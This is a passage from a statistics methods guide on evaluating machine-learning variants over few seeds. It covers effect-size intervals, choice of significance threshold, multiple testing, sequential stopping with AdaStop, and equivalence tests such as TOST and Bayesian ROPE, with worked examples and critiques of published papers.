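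Effect sizes based on F usually have 90% confidence intervals rather than 95% ones. As the online guide *Reporting Confidence Intervals* explains, η² can't be negative and the F-test uses only one end of the distribution. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so its lower limit is above zero exactly when p is below .05. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so it corresponds to a test at α = .025. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 0 to .62, so it includes zero even though the test is significant at .05.

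The effectsize package instead prints one-sided 95% intervals, with the upper limit fixed at 1. The lower limit matches that of a two-sided 90% interval, but a reader who mistakes the 1 for an estimated limit will think the data are even less informative than they are.

These intervals are for the population value, which η², ω² and ε² all estimate, so the same interval can be reported with any of the three. Kroes and Finley recommend a function in the R package MBESS that needs only F, its degrees of freedom and the number of observations. The result is easy to check against the F test. In one of their examples, with F = 31.5 and 100 observations, they report a 95% interval from 0 to .62, but a lower limit of zero is implausible for such a large F. They had entered 1 for the error degrees of freedom, which should be 96 in a two-by-two design. With 96, the interval would be roughly .11 to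 .37.

In Abeykoonge's simulations with no true difference and five observations per group, the noncentral F method gave an unusable interval 3% of the time for η² and 64% of the time for ω² and ε². Abeykoonge attributes the failures for η² to occasional numerical problems, but the method itself should fail about 2.5% of the time, because when F is extremely low, no positive λ is compatible with it and both limits are zero. The failures for ω² and ε² occur about as often as F falls below 1, so the software apparently derived their intervals from estimates it had already set to zero. Calculating the interval directly from F avoids most of these failures.

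In the same simulations, percentile bootstrap intervals for η² never included the true value when it was zero, even with 100 observations per group, because resampled means always differ a little. When the true η² was .138 and each group had five observations, the intervals included it 82.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

Skewed scores are a problem for every method. At the same true effect, the noncentral F intervals for η² included the true value in 91% of simulations with five skewed observations per group, but in only 75% with 100. More runs make the interval narrower, but it still assumes normality, so it is a rough guide when scores have a long tail. Another method, based on the chi-squared distribution, treats the variance as known. *Accurate confidence interval estimation for non-centrality parameters and effect size indices* (2021) shows that this method's intervals include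 the true value too rarely when the variance is estimated, and that the problem gets worse as the sample grows.

### How a poor variant raises eta-squared

Even an exact value of η² would depend on which variants the team chose to compare. Suppose the team leaves A, B and C unchanged and adds a variant D that scores 44, 48, 50, 52 and 56. D has a mean of 50 and the same spread as the others.

| | A, B and C | A, B, C and D |
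|---|---|---|
| SS between | 160 | 1,660 |
| SS within | 240 | 320 |
| F | 4.00 | 27.7 |
| η² | .40 | .84 |
| ω² | .29 | .80 |
| C − A | 8 points | 8 points |
| Tukey's 95% interval for C − A | 0.5 to 15.5 | −0.1 to 16.1 |

The effect size has more than doubled because D performs badly. Correcting for chance doesn't help, since ω² rises just as much. The evidence that C beats A has become slightly weaker, and the difference is no longer significant, because Tukey's method now adjusts for six comparisons instead of three.

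*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a paper on predicting machine faults, shows the same pattern. It compares a new network, AMTLNet, with four baselines over five seeds on NASA engine data, using F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100.

| Model | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| AMTLNet | 83.43 |
| CNN-LSTM | 83.38 |
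| LSTM | 82.54 |
| Multi-task LSTM | 78.93 |
| CNN | 75.83 |

The paper reports F(4, 20) = 8.63 and an η² of .633, which it calls large. It also reports that AMTLNet and the strongest baseline differ by only 0.05 points, with p = 1.0. The large η² comes almost entirely from the two weakest baselines. Recalculating it from the published means and standard deviations of the top three models gives an η² of .03 and a negative ω². The Tukey interval for AMTLNet's gain over the CNN-LSTM runs from about −4.8 to 4.9 points, so the data don't show which of the two is better.

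η² also depends on how noisy the scores are. In the earlier example, where each run's score was an average over 20 test episodes, testing on unlimited episodes would reduce the run-to-run variance from 20 to about 15. With true means of 66, 70 and 74, the population η² would then rise from .35 to .42, although the three systems would be as good as before.

### Differences in points and standardised differences

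The main result should therefore be the differences between variants in the units of the score, each with its confidence interval. In the example, the main result is the 8-point gap between C and A, with an interval from 0.5 to 15.5. Adding D does not change the 8-point gap. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* likewise reports gaps of 0.0153 and 0.034 between language-model designs in units of the loss, the training objective.

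Standardised measures are still useful. Abeykoonge distinguishes scales with arbitrary units from scales whose units mean something in the real world, and considers raw differences most useful for the latter. Many reward scores in reinforcement learning have arbitrary units, and 300 points may be a lot in one game and trivial in another. A common scale also lets researchers combine studies that used different metrics. A reader commenting on Lakens's post objected that η² is useless for such comparisons because it depends on the number of factors and levels in the design. Another replied that standardised measures still help with power analysis because they require researchers to assume fewer quantities.

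A standardised difference between two variants is better than η² for comparisons across metrics because it doesn't depend on which other variants the team included. The simplest is Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the run-to-run standard deviation. For C and A it is 8/4.47 = 1.8, or about 1.7 after correcting for small samples.

Another option is the Vargha–Delaney measure, the probability that a random run of one variant beats a random run of the other, with ties counting as half. C wins 22 of the 25 possible pairings with A and ties two, which gives 23/25 = .92. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reporting this measure beside the p-value when comparing systems over seeds. It argues that with enough repetitions any difference becomes significant, so only an effect size can show whether the difference matters. With five runs,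 the more common problem is missing a real difference. An effect size is still useful in that case if readers can see how uncertain it is.

A standardised difference is more uncertain than it looks because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. In the example, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 3.2 to 7.4 points. Even if the 8-point gap were exact, d could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5.

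The problem is worse with fewer observations. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) used only four participants to evaluate a system that helps people write prompts. For the completeness of the prompts, d was 9.69 when calculated from the spread of the scores and 5.38 when calculated from the spread of each person's change. For mental workload, the second method gave the larger effect, −3.95 against −2.60. The paper warns against taking the 9.69 literally and does not use these figures to plan the next study. It relies mainly on how many of the four participants changed in the same direction. This count is easier to interpret, but all four would change in the same direction by chance in one experiment out of eight. The gap of more than nine standard deviations between VEP-RL and DAPO needs similar caution because it rests on three runs of each method, and the gain of 3.15 percentage points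 is easier to interpret.

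## Setting the significance threshold

With p = .047, the running example is significant at α = .05 but not at .01 or .005. Whether the difference among variants A, B and C counts as significant therefore depends on the threshold the team chose. Some researchers keep the customary .05, others want a lower value or one chosen for each study, and some would drop thresholds.

α is the false-positive rate among comparisons in which the variants are equally good. It refers to a single planned test whose assumptions hold. It doesn't determine how many of a field's significant results are false, because that also depends on how often the variants really differ and on the power of the tests.

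### The share of significant results that are false

Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, give an approximate formula. If φ is the proportion of comparisons with no true difference and 1 − β is the power, then:

share of significant results that are false = αφ/(αφ + (1 − β)(1 − φ))

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,100 comparisons of three variants, with five runs of each, and the variants really differ in 100 of them. At α = .05, the 1,000 comparisons without a difference produce 50 false positives. If the real differences have an f of 0.4, which in the running example means 4.4 points between the best and worst variant, power is .21 and the test detects 21 of the 100. Of the 71 significant results, 50 (70%) are false positives.

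| Runs per variant | True effect | α | False positives | Real differences found | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | f = 0.4 | .05 | 50 | 21 | 70% |
| 5 | f = 0.4 | .005 | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| 5 | f = 1.0 | .05 | 50 | 87 | 36% |
| 5 | f = 1.0 | .005 | 5 | 49 | 9% |
| 22 | f = 0.4 | .05 | 50 | 82 | 38% |
| 22 | f = 0.4 | .005 | 5 | 51 | 9% |

With five runs and modest effects, the stricter threshold removes 45 of the 50 false positives but also 17 of the 21 real findings, so 5 of the 9 remaining significant results are false. It works much better with 22 runs, where the share of significant results that are false falls from 38% to 9% and the test still detects half of the real differences.

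The assumption that one comparison in eleven involves a real difference comes from psychology, where Benjamin and colleagues infer it from prediction markets and replication results. The rate for machine-learning components could be quite different. If it were one half, the first two shares in the table would be 19% and 11%.

The formula also treats all significant results alike, although a p-value just under .05 is weaker evidence than one of .0001. A Bayes factor measures this strength by comparing how probable the data are with and without a true difference. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a two-sided p-value of .05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.5 to 3.4 under reasonable assumptions. For F(2, 12) = 4.00, the factor is at most about 4.4, even assuming the effect size that best fits the result. If the odds of a real difference were 1 to 10 before the experiment, the result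 raises them to at most about 4.4 to 10, a probability of 31%.

### What a lower threshold costs

The main argument for keeping .05 is that small experiments already miss many real differences. In the table below, the power column assumes five runs per variant, true means of 66, 70 and 74 and a variance of 20. The last column gives the approximate number of runs per variant needed for a power of .80 in a separate comparison of two variants that differ by 4 points.

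| α | F needed with 2 and 12 degrees of freedom | Power with five runs | Runs for a 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 3.89 | .60 | 20 |
| .01 | 6.93 | .30 | 29 |
| .005 | 8.51 | .21 | 33 |
| .0025 | 10.29 | .14 | 37 |

Some tests can't reach the lower thresholds, however large the difference between systems. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses exact one-sided permutation tests on a simulated racing task. The smallest possible p-value is 1/20 = .05 with three runs against three and 1/56 = .018 with five against three, so neither comparison could be significant at .01.

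Colas and colleagues recommend a threshold of .01 when the score distribution is in doubt, because skewed scores can raise the real false-positive rate at α = .05 to about .10. Lowering the threshold to .01 should bring the real rate back under .05, but they didn't test this, since all their simulations used α = .05.

In language processing, Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014) proposed a threshold of .0025 in *What's in a p-value in NLP?*. They estimated from simulations that more than half of the field's findings with p < .05 were probably false, and that a cut-off of about .0025 would reduce the share to under 5%. By the formula above, if 5% of results significant at .0025 are false, then about 51% of those significant at .05 are, provided that power is the same at both levels. Søgaard and colleagues were comparing trained systems on thousands of words or sentences, and a larger test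 set can make up for the power lost to a stricter threshold. Equal power is hard to achieve with training runs. In the example, with five runs per variant, power would fall from .60 to .14.

Few other papers seem to have proposed stricter thresholds. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation published between 1981 and 2024, and cites only the 2014 paper for stricter thresholds.

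Benjamin and colleagues, a group of 72 researchers from many fields, proposed a threshold of .005 for claims of new discoveries. At that level the Bayes factor is about 14 to 26, and with prior odds of 1 to 10 the share of false findings can fall as low as 5%, compared with at least 33% at .05. They would call results between .005 and .05 "suggestive", and in their summary on The Brains Blog they recommend treating them as ambiguous. In *Questions and Answers*, Benjamin, Esarey and colleagues (2017) explain that the stricter level applies only to relationships not yet demonstrated in several studies. In machine learning, a paper introducing a new component would need p < .005, but a check by a second laboratory would not.

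For many common tests, lowering the threshold from .05 to .005 requires about 70% more observations for the same power. Benjamin and colleagues expect researchers to make up for the extra data collection by wasting less work building on false results. They also cite replication projects in psychology and experimental economics. In psychology, 50% of original findings with p < .005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between .005 and .05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%, though from only 16 studies.

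### Justifying α or dropping the threshold

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, agree that a universal .05 is undesirable but object to replacing it with another universal threshold. They tested the difference in the psychology replication rates and obtained p = .015, which is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. Some of the original p-values just under .05 may also reflect researchers trying several analyses until one gave a significant result, which a lower threshold wouldn't prevent. Prior odds also mean little unless researchers specify whether they cover the hypotheses of a whole science, a discipline or one researcher.

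Benjamin and colleagues cited genetics as a field that already uses a much stricter threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸. Lakens and colleagues reply that geneticists use that threshold to correct for a huge number of tests and still control the overall false-positive rate at 5%. They recommend that researchers choose α by weighing the consequences of false positives and false negatives, and justify the choice before collecting data.

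In the earlier table, with five runs and f = 1.0, the laboratory makes 50 false positives and misses 13 real differences at α = .05. At .005 it makes 5 false positives and misses 51 real differences. If both errors are equally harmful, the stricter level is slightly better, with 56 errors instead of 63. If missing an improvement is twice as harmful as a false positive, .05 is better, with a weighted total of 76 instead of 107. A team screening ideas that are easy to test might therefore accept .05, while a team about to rebuild its training system around a result should require stronger evidence.

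But few teams know these costs, and a team that writes its justification after seeing p = .047 can easily find reasons for .05. Recording the justification in a dated plan before running the test prevents this. Benjamin and colleagues also argue that readers benefit from a common benchmark. Publishing the exact p-value lets readers apply their own standard.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) favour reporting confidence intervals instead of significance tests. They object that tests turn a matter of degree into a yes or no, and that readers often take a non-significant result as proof of no effect or a significant one as proof of a useful effect. They follow, among others, Ronald Wasserstein, who co-wrote the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values. That statement warned about misuse but,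 as Benjamin and colleagues complain, made no explicit policy recommendation.

Confidence intervals give readers more information, but someone still has to choose α. A 95% interval for a difference excludes zero exactly when the matching test gives p < .05, so a reader who only checks whether the interval contains zero is still using the .05 threshold. The method of calculating the interval also matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that their bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow, containing the true value less than 95% of the time.

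For a comparison over a few seeds, the number of runs matters more than the choice between .05 and .005. A reasonable plan is to fix α in advance, report the interval and exact p-value, and repeat the experiment if p falls between .005 and .05. If the team requires p < .05 in both the original experiment and a complete repeat with new seeds, the false-positive rate for the pair is .05 × .05 = .0025. The repeat doubles the compute, but it is needed only if the first experiment gives p < .05.

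### A threshold of two standard deviations

Some papers define their own significance threshold instead of using a p-value. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, train neural networks to compress the outlines of ink droplets, with three seeds per configuration. They call a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation of the two configurations.

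With equal numbers of runs, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. The standard error of the difference is √(2/n) times as large, so a gap of exactly two pooled standard deviations gives t = 2/√(2/n) = √(2n). The corresponding p-value depends heavily on n:

| Runs per variant | t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | .18 |
| 3 | 2.45 | .07 |
| 5 | 3.16 | .013 |
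| 10 | 4.47 | .0003 |

The rule is therefore slightly more lenient than α = .05 with three seeds and far stricter with ten. To match .05 with three seeds, it would need a multiplier of 2.27 instead of 2.

The main result of Hashemi and colleagues is a gap of 13.2 pooled standard deviations, which a t-test would find significant even at a threshold of .0025. The rule matters for smaller gaps, such as the one between interpolation errors of .120 and .136, with standard deviations of .001 and .010. The paper gives this gap as 1.6 pooled standard deviations and finds no significant difference, but averaging the variances gives about 2.25, which is significant under the rule. The figure of 1.6 fits a calculation that adds the variances instead of averaging them. The paper's cautious conclusion was still reasonable, because an ordinary t-test gives p of about .05 and Welch's test about .11.

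### Testing many benchmarks, metrics and checkpoints

If two variants are equally good and a team tests them on ten benchmarks at α = .05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − .95¹⁰ ≈ 40%, assuming independent tests. Bonferroni's correction would require p < .005 on each benchmark. The team needs a correction if it claims that the new variant is better on at least one benchmark, but not if it claims that the variant is better on all ten, because then every test has to be significant.

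With few seeds, correcting for multiple tests may make significance impossible. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) compares reinforcement-learning methods on several benchmarks and metrics, with seven shared seeds, and marks in green every unadjusted p-value below .05. Its sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 2/128 = .016. Correcting for four tests would lower the threshold to .0125, so no result could be significant. With ten seeds the minimum p-value would be .002, low enough to correct for up to 25 tests. With seven, the team could have named one main comparison in advance and presented the rest as exploratory.

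*Probe with Participation Trophies* corrects its p-values separately within seven families, which contain 290 tests in total. This limits the chance of any false positives to 5% in each family, but the chance across all seven could still be about 30% if the families were independent and contained no real differences. Correcting each family separately is acceptable if each supports its own claim, but not if the paper's conclusion relies on whichever family produced a significant result.

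Choosing the metric after seeing the results has a similar effect, and it is harder to detect because the unused tests may never appear in the paper. Søgaard and colleagues simulated comparisons of two identical systems. A free choice between two independent metrics raised the false-positive rate from about 5% to nearly 10%, and adding a choice between two random subsets of the data raised it to 16%. They also compared two real part-of-speech taggers on ten datasets and found a significant difference in overall accuracy on three. When they could choose among three accuracy measures, they counted nine, although the p-values in their table support only eight.

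A team can also choose the checkpoint too late. Agarwal and colleagues describe two game-playing methods, DER and CURL, whose published scores used different rules. CURL's score was the maximum over evaluations, while the usual practice is to take the score at the end of training. DER did far better than CURL when both were scored by CURL's rule. The results from 100 runs of each method supported the reverse of the published ranking.

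A team can use many checkpoints without choosing among them. Colas and colleagues suggest setting a rule in advance, for example that one algorithm is better if more than 50 of the last 100 checkpoints show a significant difference. If the algorithms are equally good and the team tests each checkpoint at level α, the expected number of false positives is 100α. The chance of more than 50 false positives can't exceed 100α/50 = 2α, however strongly the checkpoints are correlated, so testing each at .025 keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%.

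### Adding seeds until the result is significant

If a team gets p = .08 from five seeds, then trains a few more and tests again, it raises its chance of a false positive. If scores are normal with a known variance and the team tests at .05 after each equal-sized batch of seeds, the false-positive rate is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of seeds, the team will eventually get a significant result even if the variants are identical.

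Adding seeds to only one variant raises the same problem. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which tests a related method on the same racing task, extended its main variant from three seeds to five in a second phase and left the baselines at three. If the first three scores influenced which variant the team extended, the permutation test's p-value of 1/56 (.018) no longer has its usual meaning, because the calculation treats the group sizes as fixed. The paper describes this p-value as the strongest its seed budget permits. It is the smallest the test can produce with five seeds against three, but that doesn't make the evidence strong.

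Adding seeds is legitimate if the plan allows for it. AdaStop, the sequential test that Mathieu and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning, works as follows:

1. Before training, the team chooses α, the pairs of variants to compare, the number of runs per variant in each batch (N) and the maximum number of batches (K).
2. It trains each variant N times with new seeds.
3. For each undecided pair, it adds up each variant's scores from all batches so far and calculates the absolute difference between the two sums.
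4. It shuffles the scores between the two variants, within each batch, and recalculates the differences. It uses every possible shuffle if there are few enough, and otherwise a random sample of perhaps 10,000.
5. From the shuffled data, it sets a boundary that uses up to α/K of the permitted error at this look, plus any part that earlier looks couldn't use. It leaves out shuffles that would already have crossed an earlier boundary.
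6. If the largest real difference exceeds the boundary, the team declares that pair different, removes it and calculates a new boundary for the remaining pairs. It repeats this until the largest remaining difference is within the boundary.
7. It stops when it has decided every pair or completed K batches. Otherwise it trains another batch.

If the compared variants have identical score distributions, the chance of any false positive across all looks is at most α. Removing pairs one at a time extends this bound to cases where only some variants differ.

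If the team in the running example had planned six batches of five runs with AdaStop, it would have to train a second batch, even though an ordinary F-test on the first gives p = .047. Allowing for later tests makes the first one much stricter, so AdaStop can't declare variants with overlapping scores different at the first of six tests. A and C overlap because A's best run scored 72 and C's worst scored 68.

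AdaStop lets an experiment stop early when the difference is clear. Mathieu and colleagues applied it to the SAC and TD3 scores that Colas and colleagues had collected. With up to five batches of four runs, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used an average of 12 runs per algorithm. Mathieu and colleagues interpret the earlier results as showing that a fixed-size t-test needs 15 runs for a power of .80. The reduction is modest, and the team must still be able to do 20 runs of each algorithm.

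Very small batches don't work well. With two batches of two runs, AdaStop can never detect a difference after the first batch, and its power on the same data was .005.

AdaStop also controls errors about whole distributions more reliably than errors about means. In simulations with five batches of five runs, Mathieu and colleagues compared variants that had the same mean but different distributions. The false-positive rate reached almost .10 when one variant's scores had two equally common peaks, and .20 when about one run in ten scored much higher than the rest. AdaStop handles only one task at a time, so a team using it on ten benchmarks still has to correct for multiple testing across them.

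A team that wants only one chance to add seeds can use a simpler plan. It decides in advance to test after five runs and, if the result is not significant, again after ten, requiring p < .025 each time. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%, as long as the test is valid both times.

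## Claiming that variants perform the same

A non-significant F-test doesn't support the claim that variants perform equally well, even if it is the last test a team planned. With three variants and three runs each, the test is non-significant 95% of the time if the variants are truly equal. If the best variant is 4.4 points better than the worst, with the spread of the running example, the test is still non-significant 88% of the time. A non-significant result is almost as likely in both cases, so it is hardly any evidence of equality.

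Treating a non-significant finding as a sign of no effect is a common mistake. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimate that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a non-significant finding made this mistake. Machine-learning papers make a similar claim when they call a compressed model "near-lossless". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) treats that phrase as a claim of equivalence, which needs its own test.

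### Two one-sided tests

An experiment can show that a difference is smaller than some amount, but not that it is exactly zero. This amount is the equivalence margin, δ, which the team fixes before the experiment. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from drug research. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that two drugs count as bioequivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

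To compare B with A, the team tests two null hypotheses, that B is worse by δ or more and that B is better by δ or more:

- t₁ = (difference + δ)/standard error, which must be well above zero
- t₂ = (difference − δ)/standard error, which must be well below zero

The team claims equivalence only if both tests are significant at .05, and it reports the larger p-value. The team doesn't need to correct for running two tests. If the true difference is at or beyond the margin, one of the two null hypotheses is true. A false claim of equivalence would require rejecting that hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

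Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −δ and δ. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves out 5% at one end. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a 95% interval instead, which is stricter.

In the running example, B scored 4 points more than A. The standard error, computed from only those two variants' runs, is 2.83 with 8 degrees of freedom, and the 90% interval is 4 ± 1.86 × 2.83, or −1.3 to 9.3. If the team had set an equivalence margin of 3 points, the test against −3 would give t = 2.47 and p = .02, but the test against +3 would give t = 0.35 and p = .63, so the team couldn't claim equivalence. It couldn't claim a difference either, since an ordinary t-test gives p of about .20.

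The first test is useful by itself. If B took less compute to train and the team only needed to know that it was not worse than A by 3 points or more, the first test's p = .02 would be enough. This is called a non-inferiority test. The team has to plan it in advance, because choosing it after seeing which test was significant would raise the error rate.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists four outcomes when a team tests for both a difference and equivalence: only a difference, only equivalence, both or neither. Both tests can be significant when a real difference is very small and the data are precise. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), a study of language models with compressed weights, fixed a stricter rule in advance. A compressed model counts as meaningfully worse only if the whole 90% interval lies beyond the margin, and the comparison is inconclusive if the interval crosses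 the margin. Every comparison for a single model was inconclusive. Under a similar rule with a margin of 3 points, the gain of C over A would be inconclusive because its 90% interval runs from 2.7 to 13.3, even though a t-test of that pair alone is significant.

With five runs per variant, A and B would have failed the equivalence test even if their observed means had been identical, because the interval extends 5.3 points either side of the difference. For two variants that are truly equal, the number of runs of each needed for a power of .80 is approximately:

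n ≈ 2(1.645 + 1.282)²σ²/δ² = 17.1(σ/δ)²

The 1.645 comes from α = .05, and the 1.282 leaves 10% at each end because the estimate can miss the margin in either direction. With a variance of 20 and a margin of 3 points, the team needs about 39 runs of each variant. If B is truly 1 point better, it needs about 63 runs of each. If B is truly 3 or more points better, no number of runs is enough.

### A test with a 3% chance of success

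Knopov and Shvai applied this reasoning to Knopov's earlier experiment, mentioned above, which compared two ways of training an image classifier that also estimates how typical an image is. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random unfamiliar image as less typical than a random familiar one, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images.

The standard method scored .6998 and .7047 in its two runs, and the new one .7003 and .7155. The equivalence margin was .01 because Knopov judged that a smaller gain would not justify the new method's extra complexity. The means differed by .0056, well inside the margin, but the equivalence test gave p = .33. The 90% interval ran from −.032 to .043, nearly four times as wide as the range from −.01 to .01.

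To find out whether this was bad luck, Knopov and Shvai simulated experiments with the same spread between runs and two runs per method. Even when the methods were exactly equal, only about 3% of the experiments showed equivalence. Reaching a power of .80 would require 12 runs per method. If the true difference were the observed .0056, 12 runs would give a power of only .36, and reaching .80 would require about 42. Halving the margin to .005 would raise the number of runs needed for equal methods from 12 to 45.

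The figure of 12 is very uncertain because it relies on a spread estimated from two runs per method. Assuming normal scores and equal variances, the 95% interval for the required number is 4 to about 430. Knopov also chose the margin during the analysis rather than before the experiment, so the case illustrates the procedure but isn't a model of how to apply it.

### Checks on simulated and real runs

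The run-count formula assumes that the spread is known, so Knopov and Shvai tested a version adjusted for small samples in 270 simulated settings, with 2,000 experiments in each. The settings combined three levels of seed noise, six numbers of runs from 2 to 20, three levels of AUROC and five true differences. With at least five runs per method and a predicted power of at least .20, the predicted power was within .025 of the actual power. With two runs, the predicted power could be close to zero when the actual power was .18, so they advise using at least five runs whatever number the formula gives.

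When the true difference was exactly at the margin, the test falsely claimed that variants perform the same near 5% of the time. The highest rate among 108 settings was 6.3%, about what chance would produce. The rate also stayed near 5% when skewed or heavy-tailed noise replaced the normally distributed seed noise.

Real scores came from two public collections. One is the 1,000 small image classifiers from the earlier test of pilot sizes, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The classifiers differ only in their seed, so two groups drawn from them have no true difference. For a margin of 1.73 percentage points of accuracy, the formula gives 12 runs per group and predicts a power of .83. The actual power was .79, probably because the few seeds with very poor scores widened the intervals.

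Knopov and Shvai also compared real variants that shared seeds, using a related CIFAR-10 collection and MultiBERTs, the 25 copies of BERT described earlier. The table gives six of their eight comparisons, with differences in percentage points.

| Comparison | Shared seeds | Difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 point | Equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two optimisers | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | yes | yes |
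| CIFAR-10, two activation functions | 10 | 0.12 | −0.56 to 0.81 | yes | yes |
| BERT learning rates, large inference task (MNLI) | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | yes | yes |
| BERT learning rates, film reviews (SST-2) | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | no | yes |
| BERT learning rates, small inference task (RTE) | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | no | no |
| BERT pretraining length, small inference task (RTE) | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | no | no |

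The third row shows a real difference that is too small to matter at either margin. In the last row, a paired t-test would find no significant difference, but the true difference could be more than 9 points. Scores on that task vary so much between seeds that showing equivalence within 1 point would take about 636 runs per method.

The first two comparisons showed equivalence because they had ten seeds. When Knopov and Shvai repeated the test on every set of three of those seeds, only 3% of the sets showed equivalence for the optimisers and 7% for the activation functions.

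They also warn that rare failed runs can lead to false claims of equivalence. Suppose one run in ten of a new method fails and scores 40 points less than usual, so that its true mean is 4 points lower. Five runs contain no failure 59% of the time. When they contain none and the scores vary little, the test will usually wrongly show equivalence within 3 points.

### Who sets the margin

The margin should depend on the decision that the result will inform. Knopov and Shvai define it as the smallest difference that would change that decision, so the people who will use the system are often better placed to set it than those who analyse the scores. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking whether the field has a standard range and what result would change current practice. They accept that researchers will give different answers and recommend stating the margin prominently and justifying it.

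If there is no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This works badly with few seeds. In the running example, five runs per variant give a power of .80 only if the equivalence margin is about 9 points. With that margin, the 8-point gap between A and C would count as negligible just because the team couldn't do more runs. Knopov and Shvai reject this fallback for their own method.

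*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much the margin can matter. It compares ways of routing text among the sub-networks of a language model. With a margin of .02 in the loss, five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent, and with .03 all ten were. To check that the test could detect a difference, the paper compares the best of these designs with a different kind of router, whose loss was .033 lower (90% interval .025 to .041). The paper's widest margin, .05, would make even this router equivalent, so that margin is too wide to distinguish the designs.

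A team that chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always find one just wide enough to pass, so the test no longer protects against false claims. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) discloses that its 3-point margin was chosen after the data were seen. Two of its non-inferiority tests gave adjusted p-values of .051, so the margin doesn't look tuned to make them pass, but readers still can't rely on the usual 5% error rate.

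*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points, the same size as the smallest effect it counts as a preference. This choice is sensible because passing the test rules out differences of 5 points or more, although the paper lists it as a limitation on the grounds that a preference of that size could still exist. The sample size is the weaker point, because three run averages per condition are too few to check whether their differences are normally distributed.

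If readers disagree about the right margin, they can apply their own to the reported 90% interval. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) suggests showing the result for several margins.

### The Bayesian region of practical equivalence

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, propose a Bayesian alternative. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true difference, updates it with the data, and calculates the probability that the difference lies within a region of practical equivalence. For classifiers, they set this region at 1 percentage point of accuracy either side of zero, and they declare two classifiers equivalent if the probability is above .95.

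They compared ten pairs of classifiers on 54 datasets, using repeated cross-validation and a correction for overlapping training data. Of the 540 comparisons, 341 were not significant in the matching t-test. The Bayesian method classified 74 of those as practically equivalent and left 267 undecided. A single pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of it, accounted for 40 of the 74. The method also classified 6 of the 199 significant comparisons as practically equivalent.

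With the prior they use, the distribution of the true difference has the same shape and width as the t distribution behind the ordinary test. For B and A, with the same kind of prior and a 3-point region, the probabilities are:

- 63% that B is better by more than 3 points
- 35% that the two are practically equivalent
- 2% that B is worse by more than 3 points

The first and last figures match the two p-values from TOST. The Bayesian rule is slightly stricter than TOST because it requires their sum to be below 5%, while TOST requires only that each be below 5%. The main advantage of the Bayesian method is that it gives the probability that the variants are equivalent, which is what people usually want to know. But that probability depends on the prior, and the method doesn't fix the rate of false claims in advance. Like TOST, it needs a margin.

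### Testing all the variants at once

To claim that A, B and C are all equivalent, a team can run TOST on each of the three pairs, without correction, as long as it requires every pair to pass. *Can we disregard the whole model?* offers a single test based on F instead. The team chooses the smallest population η² that would matter, Δ, and calculates how often an F as low as the observed one would occur if the true value were Δ:

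p = P(F′ ≤ F), where F′ has a noncentral F distribution with λ = NΔ/(1 − Δ)

The paper applies this to a trial in which 4,580 students reported their drinking after receiving one of three descriptions of the study. F was 0.49, and with Δ = .01, p is about one in a billion. This is strong evidence that the descriptions explained less than 1% of the variation in reported drinking.

Fifteen runs are far too few for such a result. With Δ = .10 and three equal variants, five runs of each give the test a power of about .11, and a power of .80 would take about 32 runs of each. A margin on η² is also harder to justify than one in points, because the gap it allows grows as the runs get noisier. In the running example, an η² of .10 corresponds to a gap of about 3.7 points between the best and worst variants.

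### Fifty seeds and an F of 0.285

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* also inferred from a low F that its groups were alike, but it had the same people in every group, whereas the drinking trial had different students in each. The study added noise to a language model's weights to imitate aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke. Each of 50 seeds determined which parts of the model received noise. For each seed and each of 278 people with aphasia, the researchers searched 4,000 noise settings for one that reproduced the person's errors in at least six of seven response categories.

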